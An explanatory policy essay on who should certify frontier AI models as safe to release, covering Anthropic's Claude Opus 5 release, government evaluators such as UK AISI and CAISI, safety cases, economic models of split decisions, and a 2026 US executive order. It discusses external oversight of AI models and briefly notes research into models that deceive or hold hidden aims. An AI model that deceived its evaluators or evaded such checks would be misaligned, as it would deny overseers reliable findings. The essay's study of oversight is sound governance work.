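# Who should certify that a frontier AI model is safe enough to release: developers, government evaluators or both

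## The release decision and the parties to it

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose system whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced existing systems. Buhl, Sett and colleagues take this definition from the British government in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), and count only a handful of companies that build such models. The abilities that make a frontier model useful to a programmer or a biologist can also help someone break into a network or grow a pathogen. So before a company releases one, somebody has to judge that the risk is acceptable.

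Judging whether a model is safe enough is part of the release decision, which covers whether to make the model available outside its developer, to whom, and with which safeguards. The judgement depends on a safety bar, a stated level of capability or risk that the model must either stay below or have safeguards against before release. Developers have mostly set the bar and applied it themselves. Evaluators are bodies outside the developer that test models. Several governments have founded them since 2023, and private ones have also emerged. People still disagree about whether any evaluator should be able to stop a release.

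### From the last training run to launch

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Its *System Card* (2026), the developer's published account of the model's tests and risks, describes the release process in enough detail for a reader to follow it through.

The company first trained the model on text from the web, other datasets and the output of other models, then trained it further to behave as an assistant. Its staff saved snapshots during training for testing and kept a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which shows what a model can do when it does not refuse requests.

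Several of these snapshots underwent capability tests. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for catastrophic risks, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known kind of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to make a novel weapon. Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872 on two long virology tasks, both above the 0.80 mark that Anthropic had set as notable. It scored 0.59 on a virology test with images, while human experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 abilities.

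The decision on CB-2 took more judgement. In automated tests of novel biological design, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, and sometimes better. On one RNA design task, its average beat the 75th percentile of 57 human specialists. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Opus 5 fell short of CB-2 and was weaker than Mythos 5 in this field, because it had seen Opus 5 get stuck in longer work. It described one example at length, a 24-hour, $10,000 protein-design campaign that a model had to plan alone. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, while an early snapshot of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and nothing in the other. Anthropic conceded that it had not run these experiments at scale, and it held no trials with human participants, reasoning that Opus 5 did not push beyond Mythos 5. The conclusion may well be right, but it depended on the developer's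 own staff judging how much weight to give a few long runs against a battery of automated tests.

Anthropic then applied safeguards against biological and chemical risks, including classifiers that screen exchanges in real time, controls on who may be exempt from them, a bounty for reported flaws, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). With these in place, it judged the remaining catastrophic risk from known weapons to be low "but still not negligible". It then published the system card when it launched the model.

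A model is usually in use before the public gets access to it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) distinguishes between research in sealed environments, deployment among its own staff, deployment to outsiders, and incident response. The terms of release can also vary. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on the same day in November 2026, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes them as one underlying model. Fable is on general sale, while Mythos has fewer cyber and biology safeguards and goes chiefly to organisations that have passed Anthropic's verification. A body that could decide only whether a model is released would have no say over these differences in safeguards and access.

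### Seven decision rights

The release of Opus 5 involved at least seven separate powers, or decision rights. Anthropic held nearly all of them.

| Decision right | What its holder does | Who held it for Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the bar | Fixes the level of capability or risk that blocks a release or triggers safeguards | Anthropic, in its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Testing | Chooses and runs the tests | Mostly Anthropic, with some outside testers |
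| Interpreting | Judges what the results mean against the bar | Anthropic |
| Deciding | Releases the model, restricts it or holds it back | Anthropic |
| Publishing | Chooses which findings the public sees, and when | Anthropic, for the system card |
| Halting later | Withdraws or restricts the model after release | Anthropic, and any authority with a legal power to order it |
| Appointing | Chooses the evaluator and pays for its work | Anthropic chose whom to admit; the British state funds its own institute |

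Different parties can hold these rights, and much of the argument about certification is about one or two of them. One is the right to interpret test results. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested Opus 5 on simulated networks. According to the blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, it found the model's performance "broadly similar, but modestly worse" than that of Mythos 5. In its own summary, Anthropic put Opus 5 "substantially behind" Mythos 5 at exploiting software flaws. The two statements are based on different tests and do not contradict each other, but they would give a reader different ideas of how dangerous the model was.

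A developer can still choose to release a model that crosses a capability threshold. In its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI determined that two new models met its Critical threshold for cyber capability. The company released them with what it described as its strongest safeguards yet. The release decision in such cases depends mainly on a second judgement, whether the safeguards are good enough.

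Who appoints the assessor affects the rest of the release decision. In September 2026 several developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Indian Defense News reported in *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) that under the accord the firms commission outside assessments of themselves and set up board committees to receive the audit reports. The assessor is independent in name, but the firm picks it and reads its work first. The way a model is released also limits who can halt its use. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, but once it has published the weights, neither it nor a government can recall them.

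### Testing is not certifying

The word "evaluation" is often used for four different activities. Testing a model means measuring what it does under stated conditions. Advising adds a view on what the developer should do, which the developer may ignore. Certifying means declaring, with consequences for the release, that the model meets the safety standard. Authorising means giving a permission that the developer must have before releasing the model. A certifier measures a model against a fixed standard, while an authorising body may also weigh other things, such as national security, and refuse a certified model.

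UK AISI tested Opus 5 and reported its findings. Anthropic declared the model below the CB-2 threshold, chose safeguards to match and launched it. Anthropic therefore both certified and authorised its own product. A developer's announcement that a government institute tested its model does not alone show whether the institute thought the model was safe.

There are four possible arrangements, depending on who holds the rights over a release. The developer may decide alone, based on its own tests and its interpretation of the results. Under advisory evaluation, an outside evaluator examines the model before release, but the developer may disregard the findings. Under joint clearance, the developer and the evaluator must both agree, so either can stop the release. Finally, the government may decide, with a public body granting or refusing the developer's application. An arrangement is regulated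 when a public body's findings bind the release, whether through joint clearance or through the body's own decision. Anthropic released Opus 5 under advisory evaluation for the risks that outsiders examined, and decided alone on the rest.

### Where the evaluators came from

Government testing of frontier models dates from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, argued that AI companies could not "mark their own homework". Britain turned an existing taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and the United States founded a similar institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Neither government gave its institute the power to demand a model or delay a release. The institutes needed companies' agreement to get access, and in April 2024 many companies had still not let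 them see their most advanced models before launch. The institutes began as testers, and other countries copied the design.

The British body became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and has belonged to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet since July 2026. It tests models from Anthropic and OpenAI under access agreements.

The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, its main role stayed more or less the same. It evaluates models, agrees voluntary terms with companies and acts as industry's contact in government. Its remit includes leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, according to Investing News' *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. In October 2026 the government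 renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change followed an executive order that replaces "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official language. The new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Most documents about the center still use the name CAISI.

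The US center for AI safety is small for the role that some proposals would give it. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), put its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political influence over findings, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring the center prominence and money. The center continues to work on methods, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that Scale AI had built a 600-question chemistry test with it, giving the government another test of its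 own. In late November, the center asked for public comment on a draft about measuring how much a model adds to what its user could do unaided, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

Two other public bodies matter here, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the EU AI Office. The NSA, the US signals-intelligence service, has long experience of cyber attack and defence, which is relevant because Executive Order 14409 singles out models by a classified threshold of cyber capability. In October 2026 the NSA, CAISI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued joint guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies want developers to bring in independent evaluators, and to deploy only if their own senior leadership is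 satisfied with the risk. Unlike CAISI and UK AISI, the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has statutory powers to enforce rules on the providers of general-purpose models.

METR, a private non-profit evaluator in California, measures how long and difficult a task an AI system can complete on its own. Apollo Research, a private evaluator founded in London, looks for deception and hidden aims in models. Such evaluators depend on the developer's goodwill before a release because, as the Associated Press observed, developers can limit their access and go without their evaluations. METR and the research group Epoch AI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before launch, but under severe time limits, according to *Section 2* of hugobowne's summary.

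### Safety cases and the burden of proof

Changing what the developer has to show can make a release decision more rigorous, as can giving an evaluator more rights. The developer could, for example, have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The method spread through the energy, petrochemical and transport industries after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Critics in those industries doubted that complying with design rules made firms think about safety as a whole.

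Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define "safe enough". In their example, the system's probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths must not exceed one in ten million per year. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. The scope sets the conditions under which the safety case applies, such as who has access and how much the model may improve before the developer must write a new case. For present models, they sketch an "inability argument" that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Anthropic's reasoning about Opus 5 and CB-2 has the same structure, though a full safety case would also have to justify the threshold and explain why a model below it poses no unacceptable risk.

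A safety case starts from the premise that the system is unsafe, which puts the burden on the developer to show that it is safe. If release depends only on whether tests find a danger, a weak test helps the developer, because finding nothing counts in its favour. In a safety case, the same test leaves the developer's argument incomplete, and the reviewer should refuse to approve the release.

The value of a safety case depends largely on who reviews it. Usually the developer writes the case, an internal or external party reviews it, and a decision-maker, such as a company board or a regulator, acts on it. A developer that fills all three roles has to convince only itself. Buhl and colleagues also note an older objection, that safety cases can give false assurance because a good one is very hard to write or to check. They found little empirical evidence that the method works, although most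 practitioners believe it does. Safety cases can be used under any of the four arrangements, so they don't settle who should make the final decision.

### The question and the evidence

Choosing between the arrangements partly means weighing two errors against each other. Wrongful clearance is releasing a model that does not meet the safety bar, and wrongful hold is delaying or blocking one that does. The question is who should hold which of the seven rights so that both errors stay tolerable and the public has reason to trust the result.

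No single kind of evidence can answer who should certify a frontier model as safe to release. Economic theory can predict how a developer and an evaluator would behave given their interests and information, but only as far as its assumptions hold. Laws, agreements and company policies establish who may formally decide. The disputed releases of 2026 reveal more about who decides in practice, though they are few and the parties give different accounts of them. Studies of model testing bear on whether an evaluator could know enough to certify anything. Other industries have decades of experience with certifiers paid by the firms they certify, but their markets differ from this one. Research on disclosure bears on a narrower claim, that publishing evaluators' findings moves authority away from developers and towards regulation. Hardly any of the policy proposals have been tried, so they are evidence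 of what their designers think is feasible.

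## What economic theory says about splitting the decision

Economists have long studied decisions that one party proposes and another approves. Most of this work concerns questions within companies, such as who should approve a manager's investment, how much a head office should let its divisions decide, and how many people must agree before a firm backs a project. It needs adjusting to apply to AI releases, because releasing a model can badly hurt people who have no dealings with the developer.

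### Separating the proposal from its approval

Large companies survive even though their managers often own little of them. To explain why, *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divides a decision into four steps: initiating a proposal, ratifying it, carrying it out and monitoring the results. Its hypothesis is that where managers bear little of the gain or loss from their decisions, the organisations that last separate the people who initiate and carry out decisions from those who ratify and monitor them. In a large company, executives propose and carry out decisions, while a board ratifies and monitors those decisions and can dismiss the executives.

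Small firms often don't separate deciding from checking. When one or two people have the knowledge a decision needs, passing it to a separate reviewer is hard, so it makes sense for them to do both. They stay careful because they own the business and bear the losses from their mistakes.

In Fama and Jensen's terms, the developer's research and product staff initiate and carry out a model release. Ratification covers testing the model, interpreting the results and deciding whether to release it, while monitoring includes the right to halt the release later. The developer's own board could ratify the release if only its shareholders were at risk, but the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen mostly own no shares in the developer and have no contract with it. For such risks, Fama and Jensen's reasoning favours a ratifier who answers to the public.

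Their evidence, though, covers only private organisations based on voluntary contracts, where poor control drives away investors and customers until better-run rivals win. People who have no dealings with a developer cannot punish it by taking their money elsewhere. A company that skips checks on harm to outsiders may even beat more careful competitors to market, so the separation might never arise unless a government imposes it.

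A developer knows more about its model than outsiders do, which is a reason to let it both make the release decision and check it. But Fama and Jensen expected even small, simple nonprofits to separate these roles, though combining them would be more efficient if managers could be trusted. Knowing the most about a model is therefore not enough to entitle a developer to certify it. The gap in knowledge still leaves the practical problem of how an outside ratifier could learn enough to disagree.

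### Formal and real authority

Someone who must approve a proposal but cannot judge it will tend to accept it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this problem. Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. In the model, a principal and an agent each spend effort trying to tell apart several projects that look alike at first, some of them bad. If the principal succeeds, she picks the project she likes best. If only the agent succeeds, he proposes his own favourite. She approves it if their interests overlap enough for his choice to be better for her than doing nothing, which gives him real authority while she keeps formal authority.

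A public evaluator with a veto can stand for the principal, and the developer for the agent. The projects are different ways of releasing the model, such as selling it to anyone or only to verified customers, with stronger or weaker safeguards. Suppose the evaluator fully understands three releases in ten. It has real authority over those three, and it approves what the developer proposes in the other seven. A law could therefore give an evaluator a veto and leave most release decisions much as they were.

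Overruling the agent more often weakens his incentive to investigate. Suppose he gains b from his favourite project and βb from the principal's favourite, and the principal becomes informed with probability E. When she can overrule him, learning about the projects is worth (1 − E)b to him, because his knowledge gets him his favourite project only if she is uninformed. When he has the final say, it is worth (1 − βE)b. If E is 0.6 and β is 0.5, learning is worth 0.4b to him when she can overrule him and 0.7b when she can't. An agent with the final say therefore investigates more, which Aghion and Tirole call initiative. The principal has to trade that initiative against her own control.

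Whether a veto would make developers investigate safety less depends on what the evaluator is checking. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with ordinary monitoring, where both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong, as with tax evasion or embezzlement, and closer checking improves behaviour. Concealing a bad test result and releasing a model that plainly fails the safety standard are wrongs of this kind. Working out which safeguards will contain a new ability is more like the search for a good project in Aghion and Tirole's model. A developer has less reason to look for a solution if it expects the evaluator to impose its own.

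The model also suggests that the principal should keep formal authority, here a government veto, over decisions that matter greatly to her, that she cannot trust the agent to make, or that she already understands well. Cyber capability fits all these conditions better than most risks, because the NSA already knows the field well. A veto is harder to justify where only the developer's staff understand the evidence.

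Who has the final say also affects how much the developer tells the evaluator. In one version of the model, the agent has information that would make the principal's investigation easier, and no contract can force him to share it. If their interests are far apart and the principal has the final say, the agent withholds the information, because a better-informed principal would overrule him more often. An agent who has the final say himself can share it without that risk. If their interests are close, giving the principal the final say may encourage the agent to share. Aghion and Tirole doubt that an agent with the final say would always be as open if money could change hands.

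*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, reports a similar concern that turning UK AISI into a regulator would hamper its work with companies. It suggests keeping the institute separate, as a source of expertise for an independent regulator. Developers might still be less open with the institute than supporters of this arrangement hope, because a developer that expects the institute's findings to reach the regulator has much the same reason to be guarded with both. A legal duty to disclose would help more, although officials can demand only the documents and tests they know to ask for.

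Time pressure also shifts real authority to the developer. Aghion and Tirole consider a principal who can investigate a product before launch but gives up profit for as long as she waits. The shorter the product's commercial life, the sooner she stops investigating and approves it. Frontier models have short commercial lives. For example, Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026 and two newer models in November. An evaluator that oversees many developers has a related problem because it can give each one less attention.

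Adding evaluators does not always add scrutiny. If several evaluators want the same thing, each may leave the work to the others. If they want different things and each has a veto, a release is more likely to be refused, but each evaluator also has more reason to investigate for itself. National institutes that evaluate the same developer's models could be in either position.

A government could also let developers release without permission and keep the right to stop them afterwards. In Aghion and Tirole's version of this rule, the principal loses something by reversing a project, so he does it only when the stakes are high, and the agent keeps much of his initiative. This may be a reasonable compromise for a model that runs on the developer's own computers and whose harms would appear gradually. It gives no protection once the weights are public, or if the first serious misuse is catastrophic.

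### Two reviewers and two kinds of error

Even thorough evaluators can also be wrong. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared hierarchies, in which a project needs every reviewer's consent, with polyarchies, in which one reviewer's consent is enough. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones. Joint clearance is a hierarchy with two reviewers. If a developer may take a rejected model to a second evaluator and release it with that evaluator's consent, the arrangement is a polyarchy.

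An example with invented figures shows how much the rule matters. Of 100 models, 10 are unsafe. The developer clears 20% of the unsafe models and holds back 5% of the safe ones. The evaluator is more cautious, clearing 10% of the unsafe models and holding back 10% of the safe ones.

| Rule for release | Unsafe models released (of 10) | Safe models held (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer decides alone | 2 | 4.5 |
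| Evaluator decides alone | 1 | 9 |
| Both must agree, independent errors | 0.2 | 13.05 |
| Both must agree, evaluator misses only unsafe models that the developer also misses | 1 | 13.05 |
| Either one's consent is enough, independent errors | 2.8 | 0.45 |

If the developer and the government evaluator make errors independently, joint clearance lets through only the unsafe models that both miss, which is 10 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.2 of the 10. Both clear 90 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 76.95 of the 90 safe models, and the other 13.05 are held. Compared with clearance by the developer alone, joint clearance stops 1.8 more unsafe models and holds 8.55 more safe ones. It is the better rule if a wrongful clearance does more than 8.55 ÷ 1.8 = 4.75 times as much harm as a wrongful hold.

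That threshold rises steeply as unsafe models become rarer, though it may look easy to pass when the harm is a pandemic. With the same error rates and only one unsafe model in 100, a wrongful clearance would have to do more than 52 times as much harm as a wrongful hold. With one in 1,000, it would have to do about 527 times as much. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) concluded more generally that the worse the pool of projects, the more reviewers should have to agree. Two people can therefore accept the arithmetic and still disagree about joint clearance because they disagree about how common unsafe models are.

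The result also depends on whether the developer's and evaluator's errors are correlated. Suppose the evaluator misses only unsafe models that the developer also misses, perhaps because it runs the developer's tests on a snapshot the developer chose. One unsafe model then gets through instead of 0.2. Joint clearance still causes 8.55 extra holds but stops only one more unsafe model than the developer would alone, so the threshold rises to 8.55.

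An evaluator with less accurate tests may be more useful if its errors are independent of the developer's. Only 0.6 unsafe models pass both checks when the evaluator misses 30% of them independently, compared with 1 when it misses 10% but shares the developer's blind spots. This is a strong argument for having evaluators design their own tests. Overlap in wrongful holds, however, reduces delays. If the evaluator holds every safe model that the developer would have held anyway, requiring both to clear a model delays 9 safe models, compared with 13.05 when their errors are independent.

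In principle, adding reviewers could remove nearly all error. Sah and Stiglitz point out that organisations could easily make perfect decisions if evaluation cost nothing. But Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, notes that the mathematical result behind this idea requires infinitely many components, and therefore infinite cost. More reviewers also wouldn't help if they all missed the same problems. Having the evaluator examine only the models the developer has cleared saves little, since the developer in the example clears 87.5 of the 100 models.

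### How the parties respond to the rule

Sah and Stiglitz assume that error rates are fixed, that every reviewer has the same goal, and that each reviewer answers only yes or no. Real developers and evaluators would adapt to whatever rule a government chose.

One likely change is that a developer will check its own work less if it knows an evaluator will check it too. If the developer stopped checking entirely and submitted every model, the evaluator would in effect decide alone, and one unsafe model would be released, five times as many as under joint clearance with independent errors. *Role ambiguity and endogenous adaptation*, by Christensen, Knudsen and Warglien, reports a laboratory experiment in which pairs of people screened proposals under arrangements like those of Sah and Stiglitz. Participants who clearly understood how they could game the arrangement put in less effort. The experiment's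 setting was very different from an AI laboratory, but the result gives some reason to doubt that adding a second check always doubles the total effort put into checking.

How the decision is split may also change what developers report. *Accept or Reject* models a principal and an agent who want different things and each see their own imperfect evidence about a project. The principal can ask the agent for a report, hand over the decision or use something closer to a vote. Asking for a report gives the agent a reason to slant it. A developer in the agent's position can do this without lying, by choosing which tests to describe at length and which uncertainties to mention briefly.

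A yes-or-no model of the decision also omits many of the choices in an actual release. An evaluator with doubts could ask for stronger safeguards or a smaller group of customers, which would cost less than holding the release and prevent some of the harm. The yes-or-no model also treats each release separately, but holding back one company's AI model may give a rival time to release a more dangerous one, so the benefit of a veto depends partly on how many developers it covers. And using an average harm for all unsafe releases treats an AI model that helps with minor fraud the same as one that helps to start an epidemic.

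### What developers and officials stand to gain

The main case for outside authority is that the developer gains from speed but does not bear all the harm from a wrongful clearance. Suppose a wrongful clearance is 12 times as bad for society as a wrongful hold. That is well above the threshold of 4.75 in the original example, so joint clearance is worth having. If the developer bears only a quarter of the harm but all the losses from delay, a wrongful clearance is only three times as bad for it as a wrongful hold. That is below the threshold, so the developer would rather decide alone, even if everyone at the company is honest and competent.

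The same incentives can affect the developer's own judgement. In a 1986 article, Sah and Stiglitz considered a reviewer who sees an imperfect signal of a project's value and approves the project if the signal exceeds a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold lets through more good projects and more bad ones. A developer in a hurry will be tempted to lower it, which would raise its 20% miss rate.

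The market gives developers some incentive to make their models safe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build products on a developer's AI model and bear costs when it is unsafe. These companies will pay more for a safer model, so the developer profits from investing in safety, and competition among the companies generally strengthens this effect. But they have much less reason to pay for preventing harms that would hurt everyone alike, such as an epidemic, than for preventing harms that reach them directly, such as a leak of client data.

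Holding the developer liable for damage would bring its interests closer to the public's. If it had to pay for all the harm, it too would face the ratio of 12. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, and the worst outcomes could do many times that much damage.

Officials have interests of their own, and critics of government approval argue that the public blames them more for a bad approval than for a delay. A disastrous release has visible victims, while people who would have gained from an earlier release may never know it. An official might therefore treat a wrongful clearance as 60 times as bad as a wrongful hold, even if it is only 12 times as bad for society. If one model in 100 is unsafe, a veto is worthwhile only when this ratio is above about 52, so the official would insist on a veto even though society would be better off without one.

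How much this matters depends on what a delay costs. *From Turing to Tomorrow* argues that most economic gains from AI will probably come from applying it, and that widespread adoption therefore matters more than low barriers to advanced development. If so, holding back a new model for a few weeks may cost the economy little while businesses are still learning to use the previous one, though it could cost the developer a great deal.

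Critics also say that officials know less than developers and may have political aims. A government might obstruct a company it dislikes, or approve a risky model because it wants its own industry to lead. Reports that CAISI's staff were briefing a White House office raised this worry in the United States. These arguments about incentives do not establish how often officials behave this way.

Joint clearance protects against hasty release better than it protects against excessive caution. A developer cannot release a model over an evaluator's objection, and a government cannot force a release on a reluctant developer. But an evaluator that is too cautious, or hostile to the company, can block a safe model even when the developer wants to release it. Developers therefore need a way to challenge a veto. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) points out, in favour of government approval,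 that its procedures contain legal safeguards for developers who feel wronged.

### When the evidence is thin

Tests will often not settle whether a model is safe. The release decision then depends on who bears the burden of proof. A safety case places that burden on the developer.

Suppose again that 10 of 100 models are unsafe, and the only available test detects 30% of the unsafe ones and never raises a false alarm. Three unsafe models fail, and the other seven pass along with all 90 safe ones. A model that passes therefore still has a 7.2% chance of being unsafe, down from 10%. All 97 are released if the evaluator must prove that a model is unsafe, but none are if the developer must show that the chance is below 2%. A test without false alarms would have to detect about 82% of unsafe models for those that pass to meet that standard.

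Neither rule is obviously right. Releasing all 97 models that passed the test does less harm than holding them all, unless a wrongful clearance is more than about 13 times as harmful as a wrongful hold. Without the test, that threshold would have been 9 times. The weak test is therefore useful, but far less useful than the phrase "no evidence of danger" implies.

The essay *Shifting the burden of proof* argues that developers should have to prove their models are safe because the possible harm is much larger than the gain from earlier release, tests may never detect every danger, and developers have more money, expertise and access than outside auditors. It compares the proposal to drug approval, where the manufacturer has to supply the research. It also concedes that nobody has yet specified what evidence would be enough. Without a clear standard, an official could demand more proof indefinitely.

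Putting the burden of proof on the developer would also help an evaluator that knows less than the developer. Aghion and Tirole find that an uninformed principal approves what the agent proposes, but they describe an exception. If one possible project would harm her, and the agent can give her evidence that she can check, she can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled that project out. An evaluator that does this does not have to find the danger itself, and a developer that wants to release has a strong reason to investigate. This works only if the evaluator can verify the evidence. Otherwise, it must either trust the developer or refuse.

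A model that has not been shown to be safe need not be held back indefinitely. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that when tests do not show acceptable safety, a regulator could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* would have developers make a safety case for release before development begins. This would leave more time to fill gaps in the evidence, but a developer can say little about the abilities of a model it has not yet trained.

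The cost of gathering evidence is the best theoretical reason for leaving the decision with the developer. In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) modelled an informer who pays for research to persuade an evaluator, and applied the model to drug approval. They found that giving the informer authority is best for society when information is costly enough. But they measured social welfare as the sum of the informer's and the evaluator's payoffs, so their result supports developers' authority over dangerous models only if the evaluator's payoff includes the harm to everyone else.

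Under joint clearance, a government must also decide what happens if the evaluator hasn't reached a conclusion by the deadline. If the release goes ahead, the burden falls on the evaluator, and a developer gains by handing over its evidence late. If the release has to wait, the burden falls on the developer, and an understaffed evaluator can block a model without finding anything wrong with it.

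## What laws, agreements and company policies provide

Few laws require an evaluator's consent before a release, and without that requirement it doesn't matter who bears the burden when time runs out. China comes closest, because providers there must complete a filing before they offer a chatbot to the public. The European Union can restrict a model that is on its market. The United States and Britain rely mainly on agreements that developers may decline. Company policies cover most of the rest, and they leave the release decision to the company.

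### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Most of its provisions concern the defence of computer networks. Section 3, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to produce a classified test of cyber capability and a voluntary framework through which developers could show their models to the government.

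Under section 3(a), a model whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Several agencies work out the threshold, and the NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The wording leaves unclear whether the director sets the threshold, applies it to particular models, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both, and objects that nobody outside the agencies could then catch a mistake. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know beforehand whether a model will qualify, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria, although it usually can on a federal standard.

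Crossing the threshold only brings a model within the voluntary arrangements of section 3(b). Under these, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that receive it early. The developer may still sell a model that crosses the threshold, and falling below it does not show that a model is safe. For example, a model that could help someone grow a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

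The 30 days come before the model goes to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and the general public may have to wait longer. The period is a maximum, so a developer that gave officials a model two days before sending it to its partners would still be within the order's terms. The figure in an earlier draft was 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order does not specify which tests officials should run, whether they must report back, or what follows if they find something alarming.

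The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the arrangement could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It adds that the order provides no new money and leaves the agencies' technical roles unclear. Collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems could also attract attackers.

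Early access is also meant to get covered models to network defenders. The order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that should get better cyber tools. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* recounts that Anthropic had already released a model this way in April, when it gave Mythos to selected partners so that they could strengthen their systems before wider release. Three days after the order, a presidential memorandum directed national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. The government is therefore both a reviewer of these models and a keen customer for them. That interest need not corrupt its judgement, but a certifier would ideally not have it.

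Under section 3(c), nothing in the section may be read as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore cannot use section 3 to require a licence, but Congress could still pass a licensing law, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other statutes. The administration has used such powers, notably when it made Anthropic suspend access to a model under export controls. Section 5 also gives no one a right to enforce the order in court, so neither a developer unhappy with a designation nor a hospital that wanted a model reviewed for longer could sue under it.

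### The framework made under the order

Officials finished the framework at the end of July. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which summarises an index the government produced in a lawsuit, describes a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government has declined to release the document, so outsiders know about it only from the order, the index and press reports.

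Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the framework was meant to set rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property while officials have a model. A day later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) added that the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and that officials from several parts of the administration would review them. Companies at a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Companies that were not invited did not know what it contained.

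The index lists 28 emails and letters, dated from 25 June to 17 September, telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared to use a covered model before release. The government says it is withholding them because the names derive from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office. Developers therefore seem to propose customers for officials to clear. If so, officials share the decision about who gets a model first, and were already doing so five weeks before the framework was complete. Nothing in the index suggests that they also clear the general release.

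The law firm Ropes & Gray expects that the voluntary terms could become harder to refuse as more companies accept them, because a company that stays out may face informal pressure or look careless beside its competitors. The order gives officials no means of punishing a refusal, but the forecast is consistent with what the administration has done since the summer. It has asked for more, first through an accord and then through demands for incident reports.

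### The CAISI agreements

CAISI gets access to models through separate agreements, which predate the order. In the first agreements, made in August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI promised the government access to major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include every frontier developer.

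On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers with such agreements to five. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. But the agreements give CAISI only a shared right to test, so a developer that had signed one could still release a model before CAISI finished testing it, or after CAISI had expressed strong doubts.

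The terms of CAISI's agreements also depend on who is in office. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the center renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. An evaluator without a statute can adapt quickly, and CAISI added three developers without waiting for Congress. But it can also suffer sudden setbacks. N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad* reports that the government hired a director for the center in April and dismissed him within days, and that his successor resigned after a few months.

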